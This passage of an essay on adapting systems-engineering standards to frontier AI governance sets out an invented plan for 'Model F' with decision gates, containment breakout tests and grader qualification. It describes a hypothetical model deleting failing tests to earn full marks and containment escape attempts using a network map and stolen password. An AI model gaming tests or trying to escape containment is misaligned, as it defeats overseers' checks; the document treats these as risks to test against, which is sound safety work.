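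They apply this to a hypothetical system that helps a commander direct drones and ground vehicles. During planning, the project decides what the system may do and what the commander's role is. During development, testers test each vehicle separately and then all of them together, because vehicles that work alone may fail together. The tests include the commander and other operators. If the commander makes no decision about a possible action, the system does nothing further.

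The example shows that a project could fill in every stage of Assaad and Hepworth's model. They say it also demonstrates the model's effectiveness, but they have not compared the results with those of a project that worked some other way. They stress that responsible AI needs a specific context. Without a commander, a mission and a known set of vehicles, the planning stage has little to define. The three repeated activities are easier to apply to frontier development, since a developer can name someone to reassess the risk at each stage whatever the model turns out to do.

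### A plan for an invented model

A frontier developer could combine parts of these methods. Suppose a company is about to train Model F, a general-purpose model that it expects to be more capable than any it has built. The company plans to make five decisions, each about the largest danger at that point.

In the table, **S** marks a practice that the standards or the adaptations above include in general form. **L** marks a practice that at least one frontier developer currently follows or has agreed to follow under the European Union's Code of Practice. **N** marks a practice that fits neither category.

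| Decision | Question | Controlled items | Evidence | Who may refuse | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Can the containment hold the most capable model this run might produce? (L) | Data, code, settings and network rules (S) | A forecast of dangerous abilities (S); attempts to break out (L) | Head of safety (L); outside body (N) | A snapshot that beats the forecast (S); a new security flaw (L) |
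| Before large-scale reinforcement learning | Could training reward dangerous behaviour, and can staff stop it in time? (L) | Pretrained weights, tasks, graders and tools (S) | Smaller trial runs and a dissent report (L); qualification of the graders (S) | Head of safety (L); outside body (N) | An alarm that staff can't explain within 30 minutes (L) |
| Before internal deployment | May staff use this version outside isolation? (L) | Weights, prompt, tools and monitors (S); user permissions in the same baseline (N) | Alignment tests and replays of past work (L); a safety case (S) | The person who must accept the remaining risk (S); outside body (N) | A new tool (S); the end of a fixed allowance of tasks (N) |
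| Before release | Is the model safe enough for these customers, with these safeguards? (L) | All of the above and the classifiers (S); access terms in the same baseline (N) | Outside tests (L); a check that the files on sale match the tested ones (S); a numerical limit on the remaining risk (N) | Board committee (L); outside body (N) | A serious incident, or six months (L) |
| After a major update | Which of the old evidence still applies? (L) | The differences between the two versions (S) | Repeated tests, including tests of behaviour the update should not affect (S) | Board committee (L); outside body (N) | A better prompting method, or a score past a limit set beforehand (L) |

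**Pretraining.** The company forecasts that Model F will solve 20% to 35% of its hardest cyber tasks. No existing model is that capable, so the company tests the containment with its best current model and gives it a network map and a stolen password to make up some of the difference. That model fails to escape, and pretraining starts. Two-thirds of the way through, a snapshot of Model F solves 41% of the tasks.

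Nothing has gone wrong, but the containment argument covered only a model that solves up to 35%. The company pauses the run for three days and repeats the breakout attempts with the snapshot itself. These attempts also fail, so the head of safety and the outside body let the run continue with a new limit of 55%.

**Reinforcement learning.** The company plans to use an older model to grade millions of programming tasks, and nobody will read most of the grades. Under EASA's principle, the company therefore has to qualify the grader. Programmers regrade 1,000 answers from a small trial run and find 14 in which Model F deleted a failing test and still got full marks. At that rate, the grader would reward cheating about 14,000 times in a million tasks. The company fixes the grader and repeats the trial before it starts the large run.

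**Internal deployment.** Staff may give Model F up to 20,000 tasks before the company must review the evidence again. After 9,000 tasks, one team asks to connect the model to the payroll system. Because this is a new tool, the company reopens the deployment decision for that team, while everyone else keeps using the model.

**Release.** The numerical limit causes the most trouble at this stage because the company's tests can't show that the model meets it. The company has borrowed Buhl and colleagues' limit on catastrophic risk, which is one chance in ten million per year. If the outside body enforces the limit, the company can't release the model to everyone with its biology and cyber abilities intact. It might offer those abilities only to vetted customers under tighter controls, but it would need a separate argument for that. Without a limit, the people making the final decision would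 have to judge whether the model seemed safe enough, as they do now.

**Responsibilities.** The Code of Practice supplies part of the fifth column. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission department DG CNECT, explains that developers must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and risk assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power. At the invented company, the board might oversee the risk and the leader of the training run might own it. But a person can be responsible for a risk without the power to stop the work, so the company would have to grant that power separately.

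### Whether anything of the standard is left

A critic could object that a plan tailored this far keeps only the name of ISO 15288. Nine of the 39 marked entries in the table are marked N. Five of those are the outside body's power to refuse, and another is the limit on risk. These six would probably do the most to keep a dangerous model off the market. The S entries mostly concern version control, testing and records, and a good software company already does much of that. Using the name might even do harm if it led customers to think that Model F deserved the kind of confidence they place in an aircraft.

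The objection is correct about safety, but shared records and decision points are still useful. Research on driverless cars gives some support for this. In *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance*, Nolte and Maurer (2025) compared ISO 15288 with two car-safety standards and found many of the same documents under different names. A team that recognised the overlap could write one document for both purposes.

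The comparison also showed that the car standards paid little attention to the needs of anyone except the customer. That was tolerable while a human driver stayed in control, but a driverless car affects everyone on the street. A general list of processes can thus remind specialists of something they have learned to ignore. The people whom a frontier model might harm are easy to overlook in the same way.

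Common terms also help outsiders. If two developers both record what was in the baseline at internal deployment, an assessor can compare them without first learning each company's vocabulary. If only one company adopts the terms, it gets organized records and a useful checklist, but an assessor would still have to learn the other developers' terms to compare them.

Nolte and Maurer also acknowledge that their formal model of the system, which links requirements, designs and tests, takes time to learn and maintain. Such a model can help keep the records consistent, but it can't guarantee that they are complete.

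### Where the plan would cost time

The figures below are rough guesses at how long the invented company would have to wait, beyond the work it would do anyway.

| Decision | Added time | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | 2–5 days | Review of the containment argument |
| Before large-scale reinforcement learning | 1–3 weeks | Trial runs and repairs to the graders |
| Before internal deployment | 1–2 weeks | Writing and challenging the safety case |
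| Before release | 2–4 weeks | Outside testing |

If none of this work overlapped, a new model would take 30 to 68 days longer. That is far less than the six to nine months that Air Force officers feared McNamara's extra phase would add. But 68 days is about as long as the ten weeks between Anthropic's 5.1 system card and its 5.2 models, so a developer releasing at that pace would notice the delay. For a major update, the work might add two days to two weeks, depending on how much old evidence still applied.

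The company could save some of this time by writing the safety case during training and giving outside testers early snapshots. It could also follow Boehm's rule for documents, which is to be precise where vagueness is risky and to leave the rest open. For example, it could specify network permissions exactly and leave the layout of the chat window until later. Cutting short the trial runs before reinforcement learning would be a bad way to save time, because a fault in a grader can affect everything the model learns afterwards.

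Introducing the plan would take time too. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Life cycle management — Part 2* (2024) recommends treating the adoption of ISO 15288 as a separate project, estimating the time and cost of each change and starting with pilots that are likely to succeed. The company might begin with an update to one of its smaller models. An easy pilot would show whether the forms and tools work, but not whether anyone would refuse to release a valuable model when a competitor was about to launch.

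A company may also have a reason to call Model F an update to Model E rather than a new model, because doing so can save several weeks. The plan should therefore define a major update by measured changes in ability, training and permissions, and let the outside body decide which route a model takes.
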